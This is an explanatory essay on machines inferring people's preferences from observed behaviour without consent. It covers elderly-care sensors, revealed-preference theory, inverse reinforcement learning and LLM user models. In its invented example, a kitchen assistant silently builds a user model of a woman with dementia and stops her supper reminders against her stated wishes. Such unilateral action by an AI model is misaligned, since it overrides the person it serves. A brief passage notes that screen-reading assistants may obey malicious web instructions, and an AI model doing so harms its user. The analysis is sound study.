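# Learning what people want by observing them without their consent

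## What does it mean to learn what someone wants by watching them?

To prefer tea to coffee is to rank tea above coffee. Other people can learn this preference because the tea drinker tells them or because they notice what she drinks. A stated preference is what a person says, writes or signs that they want. An inferred preference is what an observer concludes, from a person's behaviour or records, that the person wants. Waiters, nurses and parents have always inferred preferences. Software now does it continuously for very large numbers of people, often without anyone asking them first. Online platforms infer tastes from clicks, employers infer commitment from activity logs, and care services infer needs from movement about the home.

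Home care offers the clearest cases, because the people watching usually mean well and the person being watched has a lot to lose if they get it wrong. According to People's Daily's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026), community workers in one district of Hefei, China, get a phone alert when a door sensor in an older resident's home has registered nothing for more than 24 hours. Over 600 people living alone, most of them 80 or older, have such devices. *Lilli Assistive Technology*, a data-protection assessment from Camden Council in London, describes a more detailed scheme, with sensors that measure door openings, movement, temperature, light and power use. The software calculates what is normal for the person and tracks changes, such as in how regularly they use the kettle or how much they move about at night.

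Both schemes use sensors to estimate what a person usually does, and treat a departure from it as a possible sign of trouble. They don't measure what the person wants. Inferring that from her habits is a further step, and most of the difficulty is in that step.

### Ruth's supper

In this invented example, Ruth is 82, lives alone in a flat and has early dementia. She loses track of the days and of what is in the freezer, but she follows conversation well and has firm opinions. After she fell in the hallway, her daughter Helen arranged for motion sensors in every room, and Ruth agreed to them. Later Helen gave her a kitchen assistant, a device that detects when the kettle, fridge or oven is used, speaks reminders and orders groceries. The assistant keeps a user model, a stored set of conclusions about Ruth that it uses when it acts. Nobody told Ruth about the user model.

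Most evenings, Ruth makes tea and toast at about ten instead of cooking. After a few weeks, the assistant infers that she prefers a late snack to a cooked supper and adds this to the user model. It then stops reminding her about supper and orders more bread.

That entry is based on what Ruth does, but she has told Helen more than once that she wants to keep cooking her own supper and does not want anybody bringing her meals.

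Suppose, too, that Ruth is often dizzy in the mornings and does not know that the cause is going to bed on so little food. If she knew, and had a calm hour to think about it, she might want a hot meal at six, even one out of a packet. That would be her informed preference, what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The idea is attractive but hard to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's idealised preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances. A system aiming at informed preferences also has to pass what it observes through a corrective filter, as Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, so it no longer relies on observation alone, and somebody has to choose the filter.

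The strength of the filter matters a great deal for Ruth. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) separates the preferences people can form with accurate information and considered judgement from the "ideal" preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. A Ruth with unlimited cognitive abilities would not have dementia, so her wishes about supper or sensors may be a poor guide to what suits the actual Ruth.

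An observer might also want to learn about Ruth's welfare, meaning what is good for her. Imagine that a lunch club three days a week would feed Ruth properly and give her company, but that she would refuse to go, even knowing this and thinking clearly, because she cannot bear being organised. According to Gabriel, the most widespread accounts of well-being are mixed and count health, nutrition, social relationships and autonomy among its ingredients. On such an account, the club might still be good for her, though forcing her to go would reduce her autonomy. Fumagalli would deny that Ruth's welfare can differ from her informed preferences in this way. The theories he defends hold that satisfying a person's informed preferences is what makes her better off, so no further fact about Ruth's good could count in the club's favour. A more cautious view treats preferences only as evidence of welfare,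 and as good evidence only when people seek their own benefit and judge it well. But many choices are not about the chooser, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If Ruth eats toast to save the lamb chops for Helen's visit, her choice reflects a real preference but is weak evidence of what is good for her.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of these things but not the proper target. This fits Ruth fairly well. Her making toast and her insisting on cooking supper suggest conflicting preferences, but both may come from a wish to run her own kitchen. An assistant that understood this would not respond to the toast by ordering bread.

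### Watching, asking and testing

Passive observation means recording what a person does anyway, without asking questions or setting tasks. The motion sensors in Ruth's flat work this way. Asking is different, though philosophers disagree about how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one reading on which an answer is behaviour like any other, and another on which it is a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind.

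An experiment changes something and compares the results. The assistant could give its supper reminder at six for one week and at eight the next. That might show whether Ruth skips supper because the reminder comes at a bad moment, which is hard to tell when it always comes at the same time. It would also mean interfering with her evenings to study her.

Watching someone can't capture choices they have never had to make. Ruth, for example, has never had to choose between a live-in carer and a care home, so no sensor has recorded that choice. Gabriel makes the same point about emergencies, which matter a great deal but are rare in anybody's record.

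The main attraction of watching people is that they don't have to do anything. Many older people have an alarm to press after a fall. In the interviews that *Access to, use of, and experiences with social alarms* reports, more than half of the people with dementia who had an alarm did not know they had it, and home-care staff in an earlier Norwegian study described clients who could not push the button or speak into the base unit. Passive sensors and water meters work without the person having to operate them. *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a scheme in Guangzhou that models older people's usual water and electricity use, giving priority to those who live alone. When the software flagged two hours of continuous water use at the home of a 76-year-old, staff telephoned, learned that the resident was staying with relatives,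 and alerted the family, who found a dripping tap.

People also report their own habits inaccurately. Wild, Mattek and colleagues (2016), in *Are You Sure?*, asked 95 healthy older volunteers with sensors in their homes to log two hours of activity online. Nearly a quarter did not fill in the log in a form that the researchers could compare with the sensor data, and only a minority of the rest gave accounts that agreed with the sensors. Age is at most part of the explanation. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 44 studies that compared people's estimates of their own phone and other media use with device logs. The correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step. The average estimate came within 5 per cent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons; it was too high in 23 and too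 low in 23. People report small, forgettable acts least accurately. In *From Verbal Reports to Personalized Activity Trackers*, older adults' spoken reports matched only 7 per cent of the spells of standing that the sensors picked up, and 4 per cent of the slow walking.

These numbers concern what people did and for how long, so they don't show whether people misreport what they want. Ruth may often misremember things like whether she had toast on Tuesday and still be entirely reliable about whether she likes strangers in her kitchen.

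*Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* (van Kasteren, Bradford and colleagues, 2017) used motion and power sensors to follow three residents of an Australian aged-care community for about 180 days, and also interviewed them. In this study the sensor data closely matched the residents' accounts, perhaps because people know their usual routine better than they remember a particular two hours. But the power data for one woman, called Elizabeth in the paper, suggested that she watched television all day. She explained in her interview that she kept it on because the voices made her feel that somebody was there, and that even when she did watch, she was generally knitting. A system relying on the log would have recommended more programmes to her. A study of three people, none of them with cognitive difficulties, cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show that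 an accurate log can support a wrong conclusion about what someone wants, and that in this case one conversation was enough to correct it.

Some of the reasons for watching people serve those who do the watching. Rowlands (2026), introducing an article by the journalist Steven Blum in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, says that monitoring devices appeal to worried relatives and to home-care agencies short of resources. The BBC's *AI sensors help hundreds live independently at home* reports that Medway Council in south-east England credits its sensors with helping to save £1.6 million in their first year. Neither easing worry nor saving money is a shameful motive, and the BBC article quotes a son who is glad that his father, who has dementia, can stay in his flat. Still, the argument that watching someone spares her the trouble of answering is convenient for the people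 who would otherwise have to ask her.

### Four ways for consent to be missing

Consent is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person giving permission. It allows a surgeon to operate on a patient, or a visitor to enter someone's home. In law and medicine, capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Ruth may have the capacity to decide what to eat for supper but not who stores her data, and she may think more clearly in the morning than at night.

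"Without consent" covers several situations that are morally very different. In the most common one, nobody asked. Suppose a video service notices that a subscriber abandons slow films after twenty minutes, and starts showing her mostly thrillers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that existing systems often give users what their clicks suggest they want, although what people click on may not benefit them or reflect their values. The service could have asked for the subscriber's consent, and she could have answered, so it should explain why it didn't ask. It may reply that she would have agreed. Perhaps she would have, but the service is guessing at something it could have found out by asking her.

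Suppose an employer asks an office worker to let software analyse his messages for signs of low morale. He declines, so his manager has the software estimate his morale from his calendar and login times instead. The manager can no longer justify this by guessing that the worker would have agreed, because he has already refused. The manager needs a reason strong enough to override that refusal, and using different data doesn't seem to be one, since the worker presumably objected to the estimate itself.

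A bystander is someone whom a system records or models because they are near the person it is meant to observe. When Ruth's friend Joan comes round on Thursdays, the kettle boils twice and the sensors register movement in two rooms at once, so the system's model of Ruth's Thursdays partly describes Joan. Ruth cannot consent on Joan's behalf. Joan gets none of the benefit and may not know that there is anything to object to. Engineers tend to treat visitors like her as a problem in the data. Van Kasteren and colleagues left two-person households out of their study because the motion data were too hard to interpret, and they substituted averages for unusually high readings, some of which came from days with guests. Ethicists are more concerned with what Joan herself is owed, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that there must be limits on what users can get a system to do to people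 who do not use it.

Suppose a man with advanced dementia lies in a nursing home on a mattress that senses his movements. Such devices are gradually spreading in nursing homes and hospitals, according to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*. He cannot give permission, however patiently anyone explains. Requiring it would rule out watching him at all, and a man who cannot call for help may come to harm unwatched. The question is who may decide for him and by what standard. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, interviewed 20 dementia researchers and health professionals in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. The interviewees commonly looked to a relative or other proxy who knows what the patient would have wished, and to any instructions the patient had left in advance. But one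 would still let patients refuse, holding that their dislike of a robot in the present moment "is also a decision that must be respected".

Ruth does not fit neatly under any one of these. She agreed to the sensors, but nobody asked her about the user model, and in a few years she may be unable to answer.

### Collecting, concluding and acting

Ruth agreed to one thing, and Helen has since relied on that agreement for two more. Monitoring involves at least three acts: someone collects data, someone or something draws a conclusion from it, and someone acts on that conclusion. Camden Council's notice to residents, *Adult Social Care use of Lilli Assistive Technology*, describes all three. Sensors record daily behaviour, care staff use the data to judge whether a person's needs are changing, and that judgement informs discussions about whether to increase or decrease the person's support. A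 resident could reasonably welcome the sensors but object if the data led to a reduction in their support.

Whether collecting data is acceptable depends largely on what the device records and where. The protocol in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* cites an earlier study in which older adults who lived alone raised no concerns about intrusive monitoring, as long as there were no video cameras. Yet even a motion sensor, which seems less intrusive than a camera, can reveal sensitive information. *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* describes research in which people with mild cognitive impairment used the kitchen and bathroom more than a comparison group did. The log that Ruth accepted in case she fell again could therefore also help someone estimate how far her dementia has advanced, which she may not want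 to hear more about. The Guangzhou scheme favours neighbourhoods that already have smart meters, so it mainly adds inferences from data the meters already collect. Some residents have still worried about the data, and the city makes participation voluntary.

Acting on what is learned by watching someone needs its own justification, even when the data are innocuous and the conclusion is right. The BBC's *AI sensors used in homes of vulnerable people* describes Margaret Linehan, an 86-year-old with dementia in south London, whose sensors alerted her son when she began having tea and biscuits late at night. The sensors had correctly detected a change in her routine, but that doesn't settle whether her son needed to know about it. A person who knows that a late-night snack will alert a relative may stop having one. Wrong conclusions cause further problems. In a three-month British pilot that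 van Kasteren and colleagues describe, 46 of 61 alerts were false, and participants found the alerts intrusive when there were too many.

The choice of action can also make up for weakness in the earlier steps. Ruth's assistant has a few weeks of kitchen data and a doubtful entry about toast. It can stop the supper reminders without telling her, as it did. It can send the entry to Helen, who will probably ring up about it. Or it can wait for a time of day when Ruth is at her best, mention that she has been having toast in the evenings, and ask whether she still wants the reminders.

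## How does a machine get from behaviour to a preference?

Ruth's assistant turned a log of kettle, fridge and oven use into a sentence about what she prefers. Any system that does this needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. The oldest formal version of that assumption comes from economics and is very strict. The newest systems use a language model to infer preferences, so nobody has to write the assumption down.

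### Consistent shoppers

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without measuring anything in their heads. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. This inference is useful only if her choices are consistent. As a minimum standard of consistency, Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that a shopper who buys basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B never buys B when she could have afforded A.

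In symbols, let p stand for the prices on the day she buys A, and q for the prices on the day she buys B. Write p·A for the cost of basket A at prices p. The axiom then reads:

if p·B ≤ p·A, then q·A > q·B

So if B cost no more than A on the day she bought A, then A must have cost more than B on the day she bought B.

Suppose tea costs £2 a packet and coffee £4 a jar. Ruth buys basket A, four packets of tea and one jar of coffee, for £12. Basket B, two packets and two jars, would also have cost £12, so her choice reveals that she prefers A. A month later, tea has risen to £4 and coffee has fallen to £2. She buys B for £12. Her purchases satisfy the axiom, because A would now cost £18 and she may not have had the money.

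Suppose instead that in the second month tea stays at £2, coffee rises to £5, and she buys B for £14. She could have bought basket A, which she apparently preferred, for £13, so these purchases violate the axiom.

The weak axiom compares baskets only two at a time, so a shopper could satisfy it and still choose in a circle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite list of purchases contains no such circles, suitably defined, then some utility function fits it. A utility function gives every basket a number, and it fits the list if the shopper always bought a basket with the highest number among those she could afford.

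This is a strong result, but it assumes that the shopper's preferences stay the same and that the observer knows what else she could have had. A kitchen sensor may register that Ruth boiled the kettle but not that the coffee jar was empty.

### Tea on seven mornings out of ten

The weak axiom also doesn't allow for moods or slips. If Ruth has both tea and coffee in the cupboard every morning, and drinks tea on seven mornings in ten and coffee on the other three, her choices are inconsistent under a strict reading. Most people would say she likes tea better and sometimes has coffee.

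The noisily rational model captures this. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always, with a parameter for how often they err. For two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B) / b))

Here U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two options, meaning how much the person values each, and b is the amount of noise in her choices. If the utilities are equal, the formula gives one half. If she values A more and b is close to zero, she picks A almost every time. As b grows, her choices get closer to a coin toss, however much more she values A.

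To apply this to Ruth, rearrange the formula so that the odds of tea over coffee stand alone. The odds equal exp((U_tea − U_coffee) / b), and Ruth's odds are 7 to 3. Taking logarithms gives:

(U_tea − U_coffee) / b = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

The data determine only the ratio of the preference gap between tea and coffee to b, the amount of randomness in the choices. If b is 1, the gap is 0.85, and if b is 2, it is 1.69. A woman who mildly prefers tea and chooses with some care will have it on seven mornings in ten, and so will a woman whose preference is twice as strong but who often reaches for whatever is nearest. Observing more of these mornings would not distinguish them, because both will keep choosing tea at the same rate.

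A system can partly avoid this problem by assuming that b is the same in different choices. Suppose Ruth also picks toast over porridge nine times in ten. The same calculation gives ln 9, about 2.20, so her preference for toast over porridge is about 2.6 times as strong as her preference for tea over coffee. But the comparison fails if she chooses her drink half asleep and her food wide awake, because b then differs.

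Ten mornings is also a very small sample. Someone with no preference would still have tea on seven or more mornings out of ten about 17 per cent of the time. Observing more mornings would solve this problem but not the other one, since tea on seventy mornings out of a hundred gives the same 0.85.

### From single choices to whole evenings

Supper is harder to model than a hot drink because it involves a series of actions, each affecting what Ruth can do next. Computer scientists describe such problems with a reward function, which scores each situation or action, and a planner, which finds the course of action with the highest total score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the software learns how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the software observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and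 Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that the observed person acts to maximise her expected total reward, and it searches for a reward function whose best policy produces the same or sufficiently similar behaviour. Later Bayesian versions of the method start with several candidate reward functions and adjust the probability of each as evidence comes in.

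Suppose the assistant considers two explanations of Ruth's toast. On the effort account, she gives 4 points to a hot meal and 2 to toast, and loses 1 point for every step of kitchen work. On the snack account, she gives 2 points to toast at ten o'clock and doesn't care about anything else. The planner adds up the points for each way she could spend the evening.

| Ruth's evening | Steps of work | Total on the effort account | Total on the snack account |
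|---|---|---|---|
| Cook supper | 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 |
| Make toast at ten | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Warm up her own soup | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 |

On an ordinary evening Ruth can either cook or make toast. Toast scores 2 points higher than cooking on both accounts, so with b set to 1 the noisily rational model gives toast a probability of 0.88 on both. Observing her make toast every evening for a month therefore leaves the two accounts as likely as they were at the start.

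Now suppose Ruth has soup left over from Sunday, so on Monday she can choose between soup and toast. Under the effort account, she warms the soup with probability 0.88, and under the snack account, with probability 0.12. She warms the soup. If the assistant initially treated the two accounts as equally likely, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the effort account by the ratio of these probabilities, about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.88. If she chooses soup again on a second evening, it rises to 0.98.

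One leftover portion of soup was stronger evidence than a month of toast because the soup was much more likely under one account than the other. But Bayes' rule divides belief only among the accounts being considered. Ruth says that she wants to go on cooking, and she may give up because she loses her place halfway through a recipe. Neither account includes that possibility, yet the soup would still raise the probability of one of them to 98 per cent.

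Even without an omission of this kind, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed". They list several further criteria that researchers have used to choose among the candidates, such as matching the average features of the observed behaviour. They also describe related methods that learn from comparisons, in which someone looks at two sequences of actions and marks the better one, but these bring back some of the asking that observation was meant to avoid.

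Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The programmer of such a simulation can list every state and action in advance, but nobody has such a list for a person's working week or whole life.

### Letting a language model write the candidates

Language models can avoid the need for the list, because they can produce candidate explanations in ordinary sentences. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) keeps the older methods' assumption that a person's actions make sense given her beliefs and what she could see at the time. It notes that nobody can compute exact probabilities over every belief that a sentence could express, so it prompts a language model to propose likely beliefs and combine them into a profile. The model uses what it learned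 about people from its training text instead of an explicit likelihood function, the part of the calculation that gave 0.88 and 0.12 in the soup example.

That makes the method much more flexible but also much harder to check. Anyone who doubts the soup calculation can change the points in the table and see how the result changes, but a language model's equivalent assumptions are somewhere in its billions of parameters.

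*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented system of this kind, the General User Model, or GUM. It is designed to learn about a person from anything she does on her computer. Its user model is a list of propositions, written as sentences with confidence scores, which the software builds in five steps.

First, the software takes a screenshot whenever the user types or clicks, and a model that can read images turns it into a written description of what is on the screen and what she is doing. The software can also take in other inputs, such as notifications, as text.

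A privacy audit then determines whether the description should go any further. It draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. The software looks up what it has already inferred about the user's attitude to sharing, then has the language model answer what kind of information this is, whom it is about, who would receive it, and whether it should go through. In the paper's example, the audit blocks a banking password.

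If the description passes, the language model writes a short explanation of what the behaviour might mean, then a proposition, then a confidence score from 1 to 10. From screenshots of a user switching between a paper and a video, it might propose that he looks at ice cream recipes while writing. The researchers found that prompting the model for a score worked better than using its internal probabilities, which were often too high. Each proposition also gets a rating for how soon it will go out of date, since "is eating ice cream" stops being true sooner than "is a PhD student".

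The software then searches its list for older propositions on the same subject, favouring recent ones and avoiding near-duplicates. A language model labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition.

Finally, the language model revises the list. In the ice cream case, the proposition about recipes had a confidence of 6. The model combined it with a new proposition, also at 6, that the user had messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition, at 10, was that recipes regularly distract him.

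Shaikh and colleagues say that a language model's use of new evidence in its prompt can be "loosely interpreted" as Bayesian updating, but in this example the resemblance is weak. Two independent clues that would each raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 would together raise it to about 0.69. The language model also changed the wording of the claim, so the two calculations aren't strictly comparable, but two episodes involving ice cream don't justify its jump to complete confidence.

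If Ruth's assistant worked like this, its user model might contain the sentence "Ruth prefers a late snack to a cooked supper", with a confidence of 0.7 and links to the evenings it was inferred from. Someone could read that sentence, see where it came from and correct it. The GUM software lets its users do this, which is an advantage over a table of numbers, provided they know the list of sentences exists.

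### From a proposition to an interruption

To show what a user model is good for, the researchers also built an assistant, Gumbo, which uses the propositions to offer help before anyone asks. It has to decide when a suggestion is worth an interruption. Let P be the probability that the user would value the suggestion, B the benefit if she does, C_FP the cost of bothering her for nothing, and C_FN the cost of staying silent when she would have wanted help. Gumbo interrupts when:

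P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP > −P × C_FN

Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that Ruth would welcome a reminder about supper. A welcome reminder is worth 5, an unwelcome one −4, and failing to send a welcome one −2. The expected value of interrupting her is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−4) = −0.4, while that of staying silent is 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8. The software would therefore interrupt, even though she probably wouldn't welcome the reminder.

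That is fine in principle, since people put up with smoke alarms on the same reasoning. But in Gumbo the language model estimates the costs and benefits as well as the probability, so the whole decision depends on its guesses about the user. In practice the rule let through too many suggestions, so the researchers limited them to one a minute.

### How accurate are the propositions?

The researchers first tested the system on email, with 18 participants. Each gave it their last 200 messages and marked 30 propositions as true or false. Ten came from the full system, and the rest from two stripped-down versions, one without retrieval and one without retrieval or revision. On average, participants marked 76.15 per cent of the full system's propositions as true, and 100 per cent of those it had given top confidence.

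The stripped-down versions produced propositions about as accurate as the full system's, at 73 and 74 per cent. Participants still preferred the full system's output when they ranked the versions. Its confidence scores were also better, with a Brier score of 0.17 against 0.36 for the version without retrieval. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better.

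The full system did much better than the stripped-down version, but it barely beat a simple baseline. Somebody who knew only that about 76 per cent of the propositions were true, and gave every one of them that confidence, would have scored about 0.18.

In the other study, five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. It only observed them on the first day, then began making suggestions. They marked 79 per cent of the propositions as accurate, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.28. Giving every proposition a confidence of 50 per cent would have scored better, at 0.25. The researchers point out that the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence in a system that acts on its inferences. Confidence scores this inaccurate are still a poor basis for deciding when to interrupt someone.

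One email participant found that the system had treated a phishing message as evidence of her interests, with fairly high confidence. The audit also missed some privacy problems, and participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 propositions as breaches of their privacy. In the screen study, the audit let through sensitive inferences about one person. It wrongly classed them as acceptable to store because the person discussed those topics with others.

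These ratings measure whether people accept a sentence about themselves when they read it, which falls short of showing that the system knows what they want. Many of the propositions were plain facts, such as where someone works, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that a system can score well by stating obvious truths. Others were remarks that most people would accept. One participant, for example, was told that they might feel under pressure from unread email. Psychologists have long known that people find vague descriptions of their personality strikingly accurate, even when everyone gets the same description. Neither study ran the simple check of mixing in propositions about a stranger to see how many the participants accepted.

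The ratings also don't show what the system missed. Ten true sentences about Ruth's kitchen could leave out that she wants to cook. And the participants were well placed to catch errors. The email group had a median age of 26 and came mostly from a university, and the screen group were acquaintances of the researchers or of people the researchers knew. Someone with dementia may be less able to spot a wrong proposition, and a wrong one could do them more harm.

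### Successors in 2026

A system can avoid relying on ratings by predicting what a person will do and comparing the prediction with what they actually do. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a month of phone use from 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time. One model predicted each person's next series of actions, and another language model scored how closely the prediction matched what happened, from 0 to 1. Only 17.1 per cent of the predictions scored 0.5 or more, rising to 26 per cent among those the first model was most confident about.

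These figures are lower than 76 per cent, but the task is much harder because people can do thousands of different things next. The model still beat the strongest alternative by 39 per cent. Vague answers fail a test of prediction, but the test measures only behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a person has just snoozed an alarm three times. A system can correctly predict a fourth snooze without being any closer to determining whether she wants to get up.

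In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer people's motives directly. They group observations that seem unrelated, ask a language model what might connect them, and then repeat the process on the answers. Nine participants compared the resulting statements with GUM propositions on a scale from −3 to +3. They rated the new statements as much more revealing of who they were (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

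The system's errors show the risk of interpreting behaviour more boldly. It observed one student only during her spring break and mistook her holiday habits for her character. For another participant, it correctly inferred that cooking with friends competed with his research, but wrongly inferred that this was a problem. More screenshots could not have shown whether it was a problem, because that depends on what he values.

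In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) accept that the same behaviour can serve many goals and that more data will not always show which one a person has. Their system, Tempo, first asks people about their circumstances, then groups clicks into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into long-term aims. If someone looks up schools and rents in another city, it might first suggest that they want somewhere cheaper to live. They can change that to wanting a stable home for a growing family, and the software treats the correction as a constraint on later inferences. In a week-long trial, 14 participants rated the accuracy of the inferred aims at an average of 1.25 on the same −3 to +3 scale. A week is a short test for a system meant to infer long-term goals, but the design seems right because it uses observation to suggest an aim and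 then lets the person correct it.

A different approach learns from whether people accept the help they are offered. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that uses the GUM method for its memory and learns when to interrupt. Coco counts an interruption as right if the user engages with the suggestion and wrong if she rejects it. That rule alone could teach Coco to stop making suggestions, since users can only reject the ones it makes. So it also searches the record for moments when the user seemed to need help, such as when she kept repeating an operation. In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Needless interruptions and missed chances to help both lower this score, which has a maximum of 1.

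That is a large gain in a week, but the software learns which interruptions people accept. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of missed chances indicate possible openings for help, not confirmed preferences. If Ruth waves away a supper reminder because she is on the telephone, a system trained this way would count that as evidence that she didn't want reminding.

### Products already in use

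Companies now sell versions of these ideas. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. Both learn mainly from how people use the products themselves.

OpenAI's Computer History, released in August 2026, collects much more. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that it records clicks, typing and switches between applications on a Mac, and turns them into a memory that ChatGPT can search. It takes no screenshots and leaves out private browsing. The memory files are stored unencrypted on the user's machine, where any program running under the same account could read them. 9to5Mac reports that each user has to turn the feature on.

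Its predecessor, Chronicle, did rely on screenshots. A system that learns from everything on a screen also learns from what other people put there, and OpenAI's *Chronicle* documentation warned that the assistant might follow malicious instructions on a web page. This problem is similar to the phishing error in the GUM study, but more serious.

In September OpenAI followed with dots, assistants that run continuously and connect to thousands of applications. Its announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that a dot learns its user's preferences, ways of thinking and standards of work as the two work together. In August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a version of ChatGPT that would continuously monitor a user's screen, meetings and calls. He said it could appear within six months, according to IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive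 assistance* (2026). Such a product would also observe bystanders in every meeting, and it could draw conclusions about them by the same methods.

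## When does behaviour fail to show what a person wants?

Ruth has tea on seven mornings out of ten. With b set to 1, the noisily rational model converts that into a preference for tea of about 0.85. The calculation assumes that the two drinks are equally easy to make, that she knows she has both, and that she picks whichever she would enjoy more. The log could be the same even if any of these assumptions were false.

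### Coffee on the high shelf

Suppose the tea is beside the kettle and the coffee is on a high shelf. Reaching it costs Ruth 1 unit of utility, partly in effort and partly in worry about another fall. Each morning she is comparing tea with coffee minus the cost of the reach, so the log gives:

U_tea − (U_coffee − 1) ≈ 0.85

U_tea − U_coffee ≈ 0.85 − 1 = −0.15

She prefers coffee by about 0.15, although she usually drinks tea. If the effort of reaching for the coffee counted for only half a unit, the same choices would mean she prefers tea by 0.35. We therefore can't tell which drink she prefers without knowing how much that effort matters to her, and a kettle sensor doesn't measure it.

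Helen could test this by moving the coffee next to the tea. If the shelf made coffee 1 unit less appealing to Ruth, the model predicts that she will now have tea on about 46 per cent of mornings, or 14 out of 30. If the shelf made no difference, she will still have tea on about 21.

Researchers call it misspecification when a system's assumed model of a person doesn't match how that person thinks or chooses. A simple case is when an observer can see a person's choice but not the obstacle that shaped it. An employer may infer from late-night logins that a worker likes working at night, when in fact she has small children and no other quiet hours.

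### What Ruth thinks is in the cupboard

Behaviour can mislead an observer when the person acts on a mistaken belief, which is hard to spot. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about her next meal. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued for years that choices result from beliefs and preferences together, so an observer needs to know what someone believes in order to work out what she prefers.

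Memory loss makes this a practical problem for Ruth. Suppose that on five mornings out of ten she forgets she has any coffee, and makes tea. On the other five she remembers, and has coffee three times and tea twice. The log again contains seven teas and three coffees. But on the mornings when she remembered the coffee, she chose it three times out of five, which gives a preference for coffee of ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

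Her toast may have a similar explanation. If she sometimes believes at ten o'clock that she has already had supper, toast is a reasonable thing to make, and it doesn't show that she would rather not have a hot meal. The assistant could test explanations like these by correcting the belief. It could mention at breakfast that there is coffee in the cupboard, or at seven in the evening that nobody has used the oven today, and see whether she does anything different.

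### The last biscuit

Ruth can also know exactly what is on offer, reach it easily, and still choose something she doesn't much want. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways other people can affect a choice. A person acts from sympathy when helping others makes her happier, because their fortunes affect how well off she feels. She acts from commitment when she chooses something because she thinks she ought to, even though she expects it to leave her worse off.

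In Sen's example, two boys have two apples, one large and one small. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first is annoyed. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The second points out that he has it. The first boy's complaint makes sense only if he would have taken the small apple out of politeness while wanting the large one.

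Sen objected that economists use a single preference ordering to represent several things about a person, including his welfare and what he will do. He wrote that someone who had no use for the distinctions between these things would be "a bit of a fool". He proposed a richer structure in which people also rank their preference orderings. For example, someone might rather be a person who cooks than one who lives on toast, but still make toast.

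In papers from the 1990s, Sen showed that manners can also make a person's choice depend on the other options available. If two biscuits are left when Joan visits, Ruth takes one, but if only one is left, she takes none because it would be rude to take the last. She has then chosen a biscuit over nothing and nothing over a biscuit, which looks like the kind of inconsistency that Samuelson's axiom forbids. Ruth may also learn something from an extra option. She may accept a neighbour's invitation to tea, but go home if the neighbour offers her either tea or a look through some care-home brochures, although she likes tea as much as she did before.

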